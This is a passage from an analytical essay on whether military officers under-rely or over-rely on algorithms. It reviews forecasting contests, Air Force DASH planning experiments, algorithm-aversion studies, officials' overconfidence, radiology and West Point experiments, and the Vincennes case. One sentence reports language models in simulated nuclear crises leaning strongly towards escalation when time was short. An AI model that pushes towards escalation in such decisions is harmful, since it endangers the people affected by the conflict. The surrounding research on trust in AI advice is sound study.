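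(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

If both sides answer the same questions, and on 30% of them only one side is right, about 230 questions are enough.

A busy radar crew could supply that many cases fairly quickly. A corps commander will not choose 350 major courses of action in her career, and those she chooses will differ in terrain, enemy and purpose. An army can pool the decisions of many commanders, though this makes the cases less alike. It can also run exercises, but then somebody has to decide which plan was right without seeing any of them tried in a war.

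### Where AI has competed with people

Geopolitical forecasters answer questions with fixed dates and checkable results, so their tournaments come fairly close to Meehl's conditions. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and the gap was already closing fast. In a Metaculus tournament from January to April 2026, a team of the best AI systems and a team of ten professionals answered the same 99 questions. On a scale where zero means that the teams did equally well, the AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the 2026 questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins.

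An AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

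The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, announced in July that AI had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Lightning Rod, an AI vendor, points out a weakness in this comparison in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*: the human panel last took part in 2024 and answered different questions. Other claims of parity are weaker still because they come from asking AI about past events, and information about the outcome can leak into the system's research, as *AI forecasting in 2026* describes.

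A commander usually asks conditional questions, such as whether the enemy will withdraw if she cuts the road. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and a better test was some months away.

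The US Air Force has compared AI with people on military planning itself, in a series of two-week experiments called DASH. In July 2025, teams in Las Vegas chose weapons for targets, with and without software. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took roughly eight seconds and the human team took 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans were not viable. In his example, it chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather.

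The next experiment, in September 2025, produced the most striking result in favour of AI. Software from six companies and American, Canadian and British personnel drew up plans for problems such as re-basing aircraft or protecting a drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the people's plans. The people took around 19 minutes and the software less than one. With a gap this wide, about a dozen independent plans from each side would normally be enough to show that it was not luck.

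The contest may not have been fair. Colonel John Ohlund, who led it, listed several reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under heavy time pressure. Most of the participants had trained for air operations only, and one had just two years' training. They worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the briefing documents so that its software could process them.

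The 97% is also the best score among several tools, while the 48% appears to describe the human participants as a whole. The simulation could not fully include the weather, so staff added its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays. Yet bad weather was Claude's example of why the software's plans had failed two months earlier. Nobody carried the plans out against an enemy, so an evaluator could see that a plan left a bomber without enough fuel, but not whether the enemy would have expected the attack.

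Drawing up plans is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley gives no scores comparing people with machines in the latest DASH experiment. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would resemble command more closely but be harder to score.

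A wargame can at least include an enemy who fights back, but no published wargame appears to have scored AI against officers on the same decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which language models were strongly biased towards escalation when time was short. This is a good reason for caution, but we can't tell from it whether officers would have done better.

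### Where a better algorithm exists

The public evidence is not strong enough to show that an algorithm does the whole of any of the five tasks better than officers do. DASH showed only that software can produce plans in seconds and that, in one exercise, the best tool made far fewer unworkable plans than people working outside their normal training.

An algorithm could plausibly do better than officers at identifying aircraft and forecasting supplies, and an armed force could test this with records it already keeps or could start keeping. Some may have done so in secret. An officer who had seen the algorithm do better in such a test and still preferred her own guesses would meet the strict definition of algorithm aversion.

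Software is plausibly better at drawing up workable courses of action, especially when time is short, but nobody has shown that it is better at choosing the one that will defeat a particular enemy. An officer who has it draft five plans and then rejects the one it recommends is not ignoring any evidence from DASH.

Judging an enemy's resolve means forecasting what the enemy will do. AI now roughly matches the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers, so it may well forecast better than an ordinary headquarters staff. But no one has shown that it is better at predicting how the enemy will respond to a commander's own actions, which is what she most needs to know. For forecasts many years ahead, an advantage may be impossible to prove, because the events may be too unpredictable for anyone to forecast.

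A government cannot test software on the decision to go to war as a whole. It could check the software's record on some of the predictions involved, such as whether a neighbour will mobilise within a month, but a good record on those would not show that the software was better at deciding whether to fight.

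## How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues found that many people turn against an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, even when they have also seen that it is the better forecaster. Officers could face the same mixed evidence if an air force tested software against its radar crews and the software won. They would learn that the software was more accurate than they were, but also see every aircraft it had misidentified.

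### What the participants saw and what they chose

The admissions experiment had four groups. One saw both its own errors and the statistical model's, and a control group had no practice. A third made forecasts and learned only how accurate its own were. The fourth made no forecasts but saw the model's next to the students' actual results. Everyone then bet on either themselves or the model for all ten paid forecasts.

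The researchers repeated the experiment online with a task in which the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Participants ranked American states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers had departed from them in 2011, using facts such as each state's population rank and number of major airports. The practice round had ten forecasts, and the bet was on a single paid forecast. An exact answer earned a dollar, and each rank of error took off 15 cents. On average the model was wrong by 4.3 ranks and the participants by 8.3.

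*Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of the largest of the five studies, gives the number of people in each group who bet on the model.

| What the group had seen | People | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% |
| Their own errors | 261 | 60% |
| The model's errors | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model's errors bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Whether people had seen their own errors made no clear difference to how they bet. The people in the bottom row had the best evidence, and about nine in ten of them had watched the model outperform them. Betting on the model would have earned participants in this study an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for betting on themselves.

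Seeing a model make mistakes can't be the only reason people reject it. In the control group, 46% rejected a model they had never seen make a mistake, and more than 40% of those who had seen its mistakes still bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues had got weaker results in some earlier, similar studies, so they repeated the airline experiment with about 1,000 people and found the effect again. Judging by the published test statistics, the effect was larger in the admissions experiment.

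In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part earlier. Those who had seen the model's errors were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts alone cannot explain the effect. Pride may still matter, because people seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves.

### Why errors count more against the model

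Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off. If her satnav had suggested the same detour, she might stop using it.

One possible reason is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. The control group in the large airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes this as a "perfect automation schema", in which users take any error as proof that the system is fundamentally inadequate but attribute human errors to circumstances.

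Another possible reason is that people think humans learn from mistakes better than models do. Participants compared the two on a scale where 3 meant equally good and 5 meant that the human was much better. Average ratings were 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes, and about the same for getting better with practice. Someone who believes this would think a model is more likely than a person to keep repeating an error. But the ratings were exploratory, and the researchers did not show that people who held this belief more strongly were more likely to abandon the model.

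The hope of perfection does not explain everything either. Among participants who thought the model more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it err bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants also overestimated themselves. The control group expected to get about 17 states exactly right, while those who had seen both their own errors and the model's expected about 9. For the model, the expected number fell from 30 to 16. Both figures fell by roughly half, so on this measure people judged the model and themselves equally harshly.

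The unequal treatment appears in people's estimates of average error. Those who had seen both their own errors and the model's estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right, but they estimated the model's at 6.5 when it was actually 4.4. On average, they still thought the model was more accurate, yet 58% of them bet on themselves.

Their confidence ratings help to explain why. In the admissions experiment, the control group rated its confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 and in itself at 2.7. Among those who had seen both make mistakes, the ratings were 2.6 and 2.7. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. So people may reject a model once its errors leave them no more confident in it than in a human, even if they don't think it is worse, because they default to human judgement.

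Dietvorst and his student Soaham Bharti later offered a different explanation, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarises: people will accept a higher risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. As Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, explains, the idea is that people become less sensitive to errors as the errors grow. Suppose that a planner's displeasure is the square root of the error. An algorithm that always misses by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A colleague who is exactly right half the time and misses by 12 the other half causes an average of

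(√0 + √12) / 2 = 1.73

She prefers the colleague, although his average error is 6.

A preference for long shots can be sensible. If a shell has to land within 50 metres of its target to have any effect, a miss of 500 metres is no worse than a miss of 100. Similarly, an error of seven ranks or more earned nothing in the airline bet. But betting on the model still earned more under that rule, and participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. So this preference doesn't explain why they abandoned the model in that study.

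### Why other experiments find a preference for algorithms

Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them how accurate it had been. The advice was always an average of other people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming from either people or an algorithm. The figures below show the average weight people gave the advice.

| What people estimated | Labelled "algorithm" | Labelled as from people |
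|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' places in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive someone would find a stranger | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last result, on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

Unlike in Dietvorst's experiments, participants in these had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the human alternative was other people. To test the effect of the second difference, Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and gave nobody any practice. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the difference came from how people regarded themselves.

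The two sets of results are consistent. Before seeing any errors, most people will choose an algorithm over a stranger, and a smaller majority will choose it over themselves. That smaller majority can disappear once people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. The exact percentages deserve little weight, though, because with nearly the same materials, 66% of Logg's participants chose the algorithm over themselves but only 54% of Dietvorst's control group did. That gap is almost as large as the effect of seeing errors.

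People who prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's may still give it too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 participants, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 other people's estimates, and the human advice was one of those estimates, picked at random. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given a weight of about 0.5 to the person's advice and close to 1 to the algorithm's. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but underweighted its advice by more.

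### What later experiments add

Few studies have repeated the part of Dietvorst's design that matters most here, in which people watch an algorithm perform and then decide whether to rely on it. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reviews those that have. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after a round of bad advice, people reduced the weight they gave an algorithm much more than the weight they gave a human expert. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) reported the same pattern in financial forecasting.

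Six other studies in the review found that people rely on an algorithm more as they see it make accurate predictions, so experience with a good algorithm need not lead them to reject it. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because people could trust an algorithm more when it succeeds and still react more harshly to its failures than to a person's. Another group found that bad advice from an algorithm also lowered people's confidence in themselves, which would limit how far they fall back on their own judgement.

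In their own experiment, Gill and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against another person, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, participants made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided whether to switch. They then learned how both options would have turned out. Many underused the advice, especially if it had failed early on, while early successes led them to rely on it more. Rejecting the advice in one round made them more likely to reject it in the next.

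Some studies find no aversion. Antoniou asked people to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and told them that the answers came from either economists or AI chatbots. They did not favour the answers attributed to economists. But her experiment tests whether people dislike an AI source in general, and provides little evidence about how they react after seeing it make a mistake.

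### The two syntheses of 2025

Two large reviews examine why some studies find aversion and others appreciation. Both measure effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Here a positive d means people favoured AI, and a negative d means they favoured humans.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to fit an individual's circumstances (d = 0.27). If either condition failed, people favoured humans (d = −0.50). A d of −0.50 means that if one person rated a human and another rated an AI, the human would get the higher rating about 64% of the time.

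Medicine shows why both conditions matter. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that patients often prefer a human doctor to an AI that is better at recognising skin cancer, because they feel their case needs individual understanding. People are much more willing to accept AI forecasts of stock prices.

Results vary widely around the averages. In one check in their supplement, Qin and colleagues estimate that when both conditions hold, 80% of new studies should fall between −0.14 and 0.67. A new study could therefore find mild aversion even where the theory predicts appreciation.

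*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 effect sizes for consumers' responses to AI, drawn from 76,142 people over two decades. The average d was −0.21, a small aversion. The aversion has weakened over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of the AI's competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, and most negative towards robots.

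The decline suggests that a finding from 2015 may overstate how negatively people now react to algorithms in general. It doesn't show that people have become more forgiving of errors, because both reviews combine many kinds of response, including attitudes to AI that people have never seen perform. Qin and colleagues' review includes studies of restaurant robots and computer-written news. It also includes the experiments by Dietvorst and Logg, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

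Qin's first condition plausibly applies to command. An officer who thinks software is better than her staff at forecasting ammunition use should be more willing to accept its forecasts. The second condition is harder to apply because it concerns patients, job applicants and customers who want to be treated as individuals, and a commander choosing a target is not the person the decision is about.

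### Whose errors a commander sees

In the experiments, participants who saw both sets of errors got the same feedback on each. Military headquarters seldom provide such balanced feedback. A commander who follows the software and strikes the wrong building may find out within hours, but if she rejects a correct recommendation, there is no strike and perhaps no sign that she was wrong. Feedback on aircraft identification and supply forecasts is usually more balanced.

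Where a rejected recommendation leaves no trace, early luck can matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 officers use software that is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that an officer sees at least one error in the first five recommendations is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

About 41 of them will therefore see the software fail almost at once. If they stop following it, they won't see the good record that might have changed their minds. The rock-paper-scissors players got into the habit of rejecting advice even though they could see what it would have won them. An officer who can't see what the rejected advice would have achieved has less reason to break the habit.

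The software's errors can be hidden too. Nobody may notice a launcher that it left off its list, and a strike on a wrongly identified building can be counted as a success if no one checks the rubble. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms much more readily when they don't see the errors. Officers whose forces don't assess the results of strikes resemble the control group, and may trust the software more than its accuracy justifies. The findings therefore predict too much trust in some headquarters and too little in others, depending on whether commanders learn of the errors.

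### After one visible disaster

The errors in these experiments averaged between 4 and 9 ranks for airline traffic and between 22 and 30 percentiles for students. Participants lost a small bonus at most, and no one was killed, so the experiments are a poor guide to how officers would react to a strike like the one on the school in Minab. The finding that people tolerate mistakes less from an algorithm than from a person suggests that officers would lose more confidence if they blamed the software than if they blamed a planner. When the known causes include outdated intelligence, they might blame neither and demand newer data.

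How much confidence they ought to lose depends on how many sound recommendations came before. Suppose an officer gives a 90% chance that the software makes a grave error once in 1,000 recommendations, and a 10% chance that it does so once in 100. If the first recommendation she sees is a disaster, the probability of the worse rate rises to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.53

If the disaster comes after 500 sound recommendations, the same method gives about 0.01. She would be right to doubt the software in the first case but would have little reason to change her mind about it in the second. But she can only do the second calculation if somebody has checked that the 500 recommendations were sound.

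The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful in war. A tired planner's mistake usually stays in one headquarters, while a software flaw can recur wherever forces use the software. An enemy who discovers what caused the error can also cause it again. These are good reasons to react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's, at least until engineers have found the cause. It is prudent for a commander to suspend the software while they look for it, but going back permanently to planners who make the same error more often is closer to algorithm aversion.

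### From students to officers

Participants in Dietvorst's laboratory studies were in their early twenties on average, and those online were in their early thirties. They had no special knowledge of admissions or air travel, and they spent a few minutes with a model they would never use again. An officer may train on a system and then use it for months under orders. She might learn which of its errors to expect, or she might already have made up her mind about it.

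The bet was also less flexible than most military choices. In the admissions experiment, people had to choose one forecaster for all ten students. A commander can accept the software's identification of a vehicle in the desert and reject its next one in a crowded street. Someone who loses confidence after an error might keep using the software but check it more carefully, and an all-or-nothing bet can't measure that.

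Officers also start with more confidence in their own judgement than a student guessing at airline traffic, which could make them less willing to use an algorithm even before it makes a mistake. In one of the admissions studies, some participants earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than coming within five. They were more confident in themselves than participants under stricter payment rules, and fewer of them chose the model, although their confidence in the model was no lower. Experience could have the same effect on officers. The national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested gave little weight to advice from any source.

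## Experts' confidence in their own judgement

An expert can reject an algorithm's advice without having any opinion about algorithms. She may simply think her own estimate is good, in which case she will discount a colleague's advice too. Most people discount others' advice to some extent. In earlier experiments that Logg and colleagues cite, people moved only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, although moving halfway would usually have made them more accurate.

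Psychologists attribute this to egocentrism and to a tendency to rate one's own judgement above other people's. In the airline task that Logg and colleagues borrowed, participants' confidence averaged 2.86 in their own estimate and 2.53 in another participant's, although the two kinds of estimate must have been equally accurate on average. Their confidence in the algorithm averaged 3.72, yet a third still bet on their own estimate. Other research has found that people will follow an intuition even while admitting that a different answer is more likely to be right.

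Experts have a better excuse for discounting advice, because someone who is much more accurate than her adviser should give the advice little weight. But an expert who overestimates her own accuracy will give it too little. Suppose that a logistics officer's forecasts of daily ammunition use typically miss by 10 tonnes and the software's by 5. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the software's forecast is 0.8, but if she believes that she too typically misses by only 5 tonnes, she will give it a weight of 0.5. Her final forecasts will then typically miss by 5.6 tonnes instead of 4.5. Her only mistake is overestimating her own accuracy, since she has judged the software's accuracy correctly and would treat a colleague with the same record in the same way.

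Recent work on AI advice supports this account. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier studies and names people's confidence in their own competence as the main reason experts rely on AI too little and novices too much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), experiment participants gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate and less if they were confident in their first estimate.

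### National security professionals and advice

Logg and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 70 Americans who worked in national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 lay people from an online panel. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the lay people did, but their average was only 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 (several times a day).

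All participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. For the three events, the advice was the average forecast from an online forecasting tournament. The researchers told some participants that it came from forecasters and others that it came from an algorithm.

Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 0.3 typical of such experiments. Across the four tasks, the two groups differed by 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large gap.

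It is less certain that the professionals treated the two sources alike. Only 61 answered all four questions, so probably about 30 saw each label. With groups that small, a preference would have to be around 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. The lay people's preference for algorithms in the earlier experiments was roughly half that size, so the professionals could have shared it without the researchers noticing.

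Logg and colleagues also report that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate. The two groups did about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the lay people did better when it was labelled as an algorithm's, which the researchers attribute to the lay people using it. This finding is based on only three events. The Brier scores here add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.5.

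| Event | Advice | What happened | Score of the advice | Score had it gone the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| A North American or EU country, or the EU, imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 | 0.03 |
| Britain formally gives notice to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 | 0.58 |

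The advice scored 0.68 on average, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. If the sanctions had come three days later, its average would have been 0.18. Adding participants would not make the average less sensitive to a single event, because they would all be forecasting the same three events.

Ignoring the advice was probably still a mistake. The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's, and the professionals knew that the advice came from such a group or from an algorithm. They couldn't know that it would do badly on the cyber question. But the experiment is much stronger evidence that they discounted advice than that doing so made their forecasts less accurate.

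The two groups differed in more than expertise. The professionals were older, and 67 of the 70 were men. People who said they knew what an algorithm was took less advice of either kind, though the researchers adjusted for this knowledge. A separate study that Logg and colleagues cite compared people within one profession and found that experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about the likely verdict in a case.

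### How far officials' confidence exceeds their accuracy

Giving little weight to advice is a sign of overconfidence only if the expert is less accurate than she thinks. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested this on 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were studying at four military colleges. Officers from Canada, Europe and the United States normally have to attend such a college when they become colonels, so these students are much closer to commanders than any other large group in this literature. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the results don't just describe keen volunteers.

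The officials made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Their calibration, the match between their stated confidence and how often they were right, was poor. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

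Friedman scored the estimates on the simpler version of the Brier scale, where an answer of 50% always gets 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials would have done better by saying 50% every time. The officials did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Online participants who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident.

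Overconfidence was also easy to reduce. Friedman gave a random subset of officials a short text explaining that earlier classes had been overconfident and would have scored better with less certainty. It took them two minutes on average to read. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it, and nearly all of the improvement came from expressing less certainty. The officials who read the text still scored worse than someone who always answered 50%. Because each official took only one survey, nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a week.

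Quick answers to a survey may not resemble the judgements that officials make at work. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman describes his own results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because it anchors later analysis, and because officials under time pressure may have nothing else. The second reason applies to an officer approving hundreds of strikes a day.

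Friedman did not measure whether anyone used an algorithm, so it is an inference that officials this overconfident would give software too little weight. The ammunition example makes that plausible, but another of his findings suggests they might give it too much. For some questions, half of the officials estimated the chance that one statement was true, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half estimated the chance that the reverse was true. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they were given. If software labels a building a headquarters, such an official may believe it too easily.

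### How radiologists weigh AI against their own reading

The most detailed evidence on how specialists combine a machine's predictions with their own judgement comes from radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with and without AI predictions. The AI was a 2019 model, so the experiment is little guide to what AI can do in radiology now, but it is valuable for how it measured the radiologists' behaviour.

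The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. In the 2026 revision by Agarwal and colleagues, when the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but on average they became no more accurate. They were not hostile to the AI, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey at the end. Before starting, they had studied its record and 50 examples of its work.

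The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked in odds, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Someone who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly multiplies the odds from one by the strength of the other. The radiologists behaved roughly as if they were doing this instead:

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

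Both exponents should be 1. Suppose that a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and that the AI has independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 8. The odds should rise to 2, which is a probability of 67%. With the radiologists' weights they rise to

0.25^0.88 × 8^0.26 = 0.51

or a probability of 34%. She has moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

Underweighting like this wastes good advice, but it can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. If the confident radiologists had ignored the AI, their answers would have stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist may notice a faint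 shadow and correctly dismiss it. If the AI then gives a 40% chance of disease because of the same shadow, she has learned nothing new but raises her estimate anyway.

Headquarters staff can easily make the same mistake. If an analyst and software both identify a launcher from the same drone footage, their agreement is much weaker confirmation than if one of them had used intercepted radio traffic.

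*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined whether calibration mattered among the same 227 radiologists. Among those of similar accuracy, radiologists whose confidence was one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more accuracy from the AI. That is a large difference in this experiment, since the average gain on Martin's measure was also about half a point. This is the closest to direct evidence for the link that Friedman's survey leaves open, but it is only a correlation. Martin's calibration measure also counts underconfidence as poor calibration. When he tested overconfidence separately, more confident radiologists gained less, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

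Specialists' resistance can also shrink as they use a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system after it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Some radiologists still rejected half of its findings while others accepted nearly all of them, and how often they agreed with it was not clearly related to their years of experience. That counts against the idea that long careers in themselves make specialists resistant.

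However, agreement is a poor measure of reliance, because a radiologist who sees a clot herself will agree with the software whether or not she trusts it.

### What the West Point experiment found

The same problem affects the best-known experiment on future officers. Kahn and colleagues showed drawings of aircraft to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, West Point, and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of the same age with some university education, from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of nine countries.

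| On easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer ("automation bias") | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On the face of it, the cadets were much better than civilians at resisting bad advice and no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the numbers of trials are too large for that. Each cadet did five easier trials, and 44% of all trials came with AI advice, which gives

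236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519

So the 516 trials must be nearly all of the easier trials with AI advice. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, which is also very close to the published figure. The advice was random, so it should have contradicted only about half of the first answers.

The "aversion" figure therefore probably includes many trials in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept the answer. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, then about 199 of the 229 trials counted as aversion were simple agreement. The cadets would have rejected correct advice in about 30 of the 59 trials where it contradicted them, or roughly half. By the same rough calculation, the civilians, who were right only 52% of the time during practice, would have rejected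 correct advice that contradicted them about 80% of the time.

These are guesses, because time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than in practice. But they show that cadets and civilians could differ greatly even though their percentages are almost identical. They also undermine the paper's claim that rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice in both groups.

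The result for wrong advice is more reliable because it counts only people who changed their answer. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Both percentages are about twice those in the table, as expected if half of the trials in the table had correct advice. In both sets of figures, cadets accepted wrong advice about half as often as civilians.

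This need not mean that they were better at judging the AI. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians overall, and whether the advice came from an AI (6.5%) or a person (6.1%) made hardly any difference. Someone who sticks to her first answer will follow less advice, good or bad. The cadets may have been more confident in themselves, with some justification, since they were better at the task. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of aversion can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

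The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5%) as when they said it was still being tested (4.6%). The civilians' answers hardly changed. This is one sign that the cadets were using judgement, since they considered evidence of the adviser's quality and largely ignored whether it was a machine, as an army would want.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the experiment showed, because the experiment didn't train one group of cadets and compare it with another. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets in their early twenties have little experience to be overconfident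 about, so the experiment can't show how a colonel with 20 years' service would respond.

### The *Vincennes*

The 1988 shooting down of the Iranian airliner would be the obvious example of an experienced crew rejecting correct information from machines in combat, and Kahn and colleagues present it as one. But they give the case a single sentence, citing an earlier report that Kahn co-wrote, and whether it fits depends largely on details they leave out.

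The crew rejected the Aegis system's output only if somebody saw a correct identification and decided against it. If nobody looked at the correct data on the screen, or somebody misread them or reported them wrongly to the captain, he never received the system's output and could not have rejected it. Aegis may also have displayed only the aircraft's height, speed and radio signals, leaving the crew to identify it. In that case the crew misjudged the evidence but had no recommendation to override. Only the Navy's investigation and the ship's records could show which of these happened.

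Even a deliberate rejection would not necessarily be algorithm aversion. A crew convinced it is under attack may dismiss any contrary evidence, including a lookout's warning. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, even though they were sitting at a desk with no time limit and most of them thought well of the AI. Ordinary overconfidence in a first impression, made worse by stress, could therefore have caused the disaster. The *Vincennes* can reasonably be cited as a warning that correct data may not be enough to correct a crew's mistake, but it is not good evidence that officers distrust machines.

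### Who makes the first estimate

Logg's professionals and the West Point cadets all gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who works with a system such as Maven may see a ranked list of targets before she has formed a view. She would then have no first estimate to defend, and her confidence in her own judgement may have little effect on whether she accepts the list. Friedman found that officials tend to believe the statement in front of them, which suggests that trusting the list too much is a greater danger than trusting it too little.

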